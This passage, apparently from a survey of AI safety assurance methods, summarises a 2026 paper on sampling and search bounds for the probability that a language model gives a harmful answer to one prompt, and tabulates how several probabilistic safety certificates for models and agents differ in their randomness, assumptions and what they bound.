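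In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in how the answer is sampled. They assume that a classifier or a person can correctly recognize harmful answers. Sampling answers and counting the harmful ones gives an upper bound on this probability, much as in a held-out test. Their new method searches through possible answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The sum is a lower bound that holds with certainty, so it can prove that harmful answers are possible but not that they are rare.

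In one test, a small Llama model received a dangerous request. Sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one, while the search proved that the probability was at least about six in ten million. Both figures apply only to that prompt. To cover a distribution of prompts, a developer could treat each prompt as a task and sample many answers to it, as Schnitzer and colleagues do with robots.

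| Certificate | What is random | What it assumes | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario certificate for whole episodes | Tasks, tool responses and the model's choices | Episodes are i.i.d. draws from deployment | Risk of a violation in a new episode, for one agent |
| Baheri and Wei | Tool responses | Complete predicates, known possible outcomes, unchanged environment | Risk of irreversible harm within T calls, for every agent that obeys the filter |
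| Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | Success of each attempt | Known reset rule; success never likelier than in the audit | Probability of completing a dangerous task in B attempts |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Errors of tools and classifiers | Valid limits on error rates, correct tool rules, no attacks on the tools | Probability that a given sequence of actions breaks a policy |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's behavior and its environment | Complete predicates, enough runs, unchanged agent | Error in the predicted probability of staying safe |
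| Nazeri and colleagues | The model's choice of words | A reliable judge of harm | Probability of a harmful answer to one prompt |
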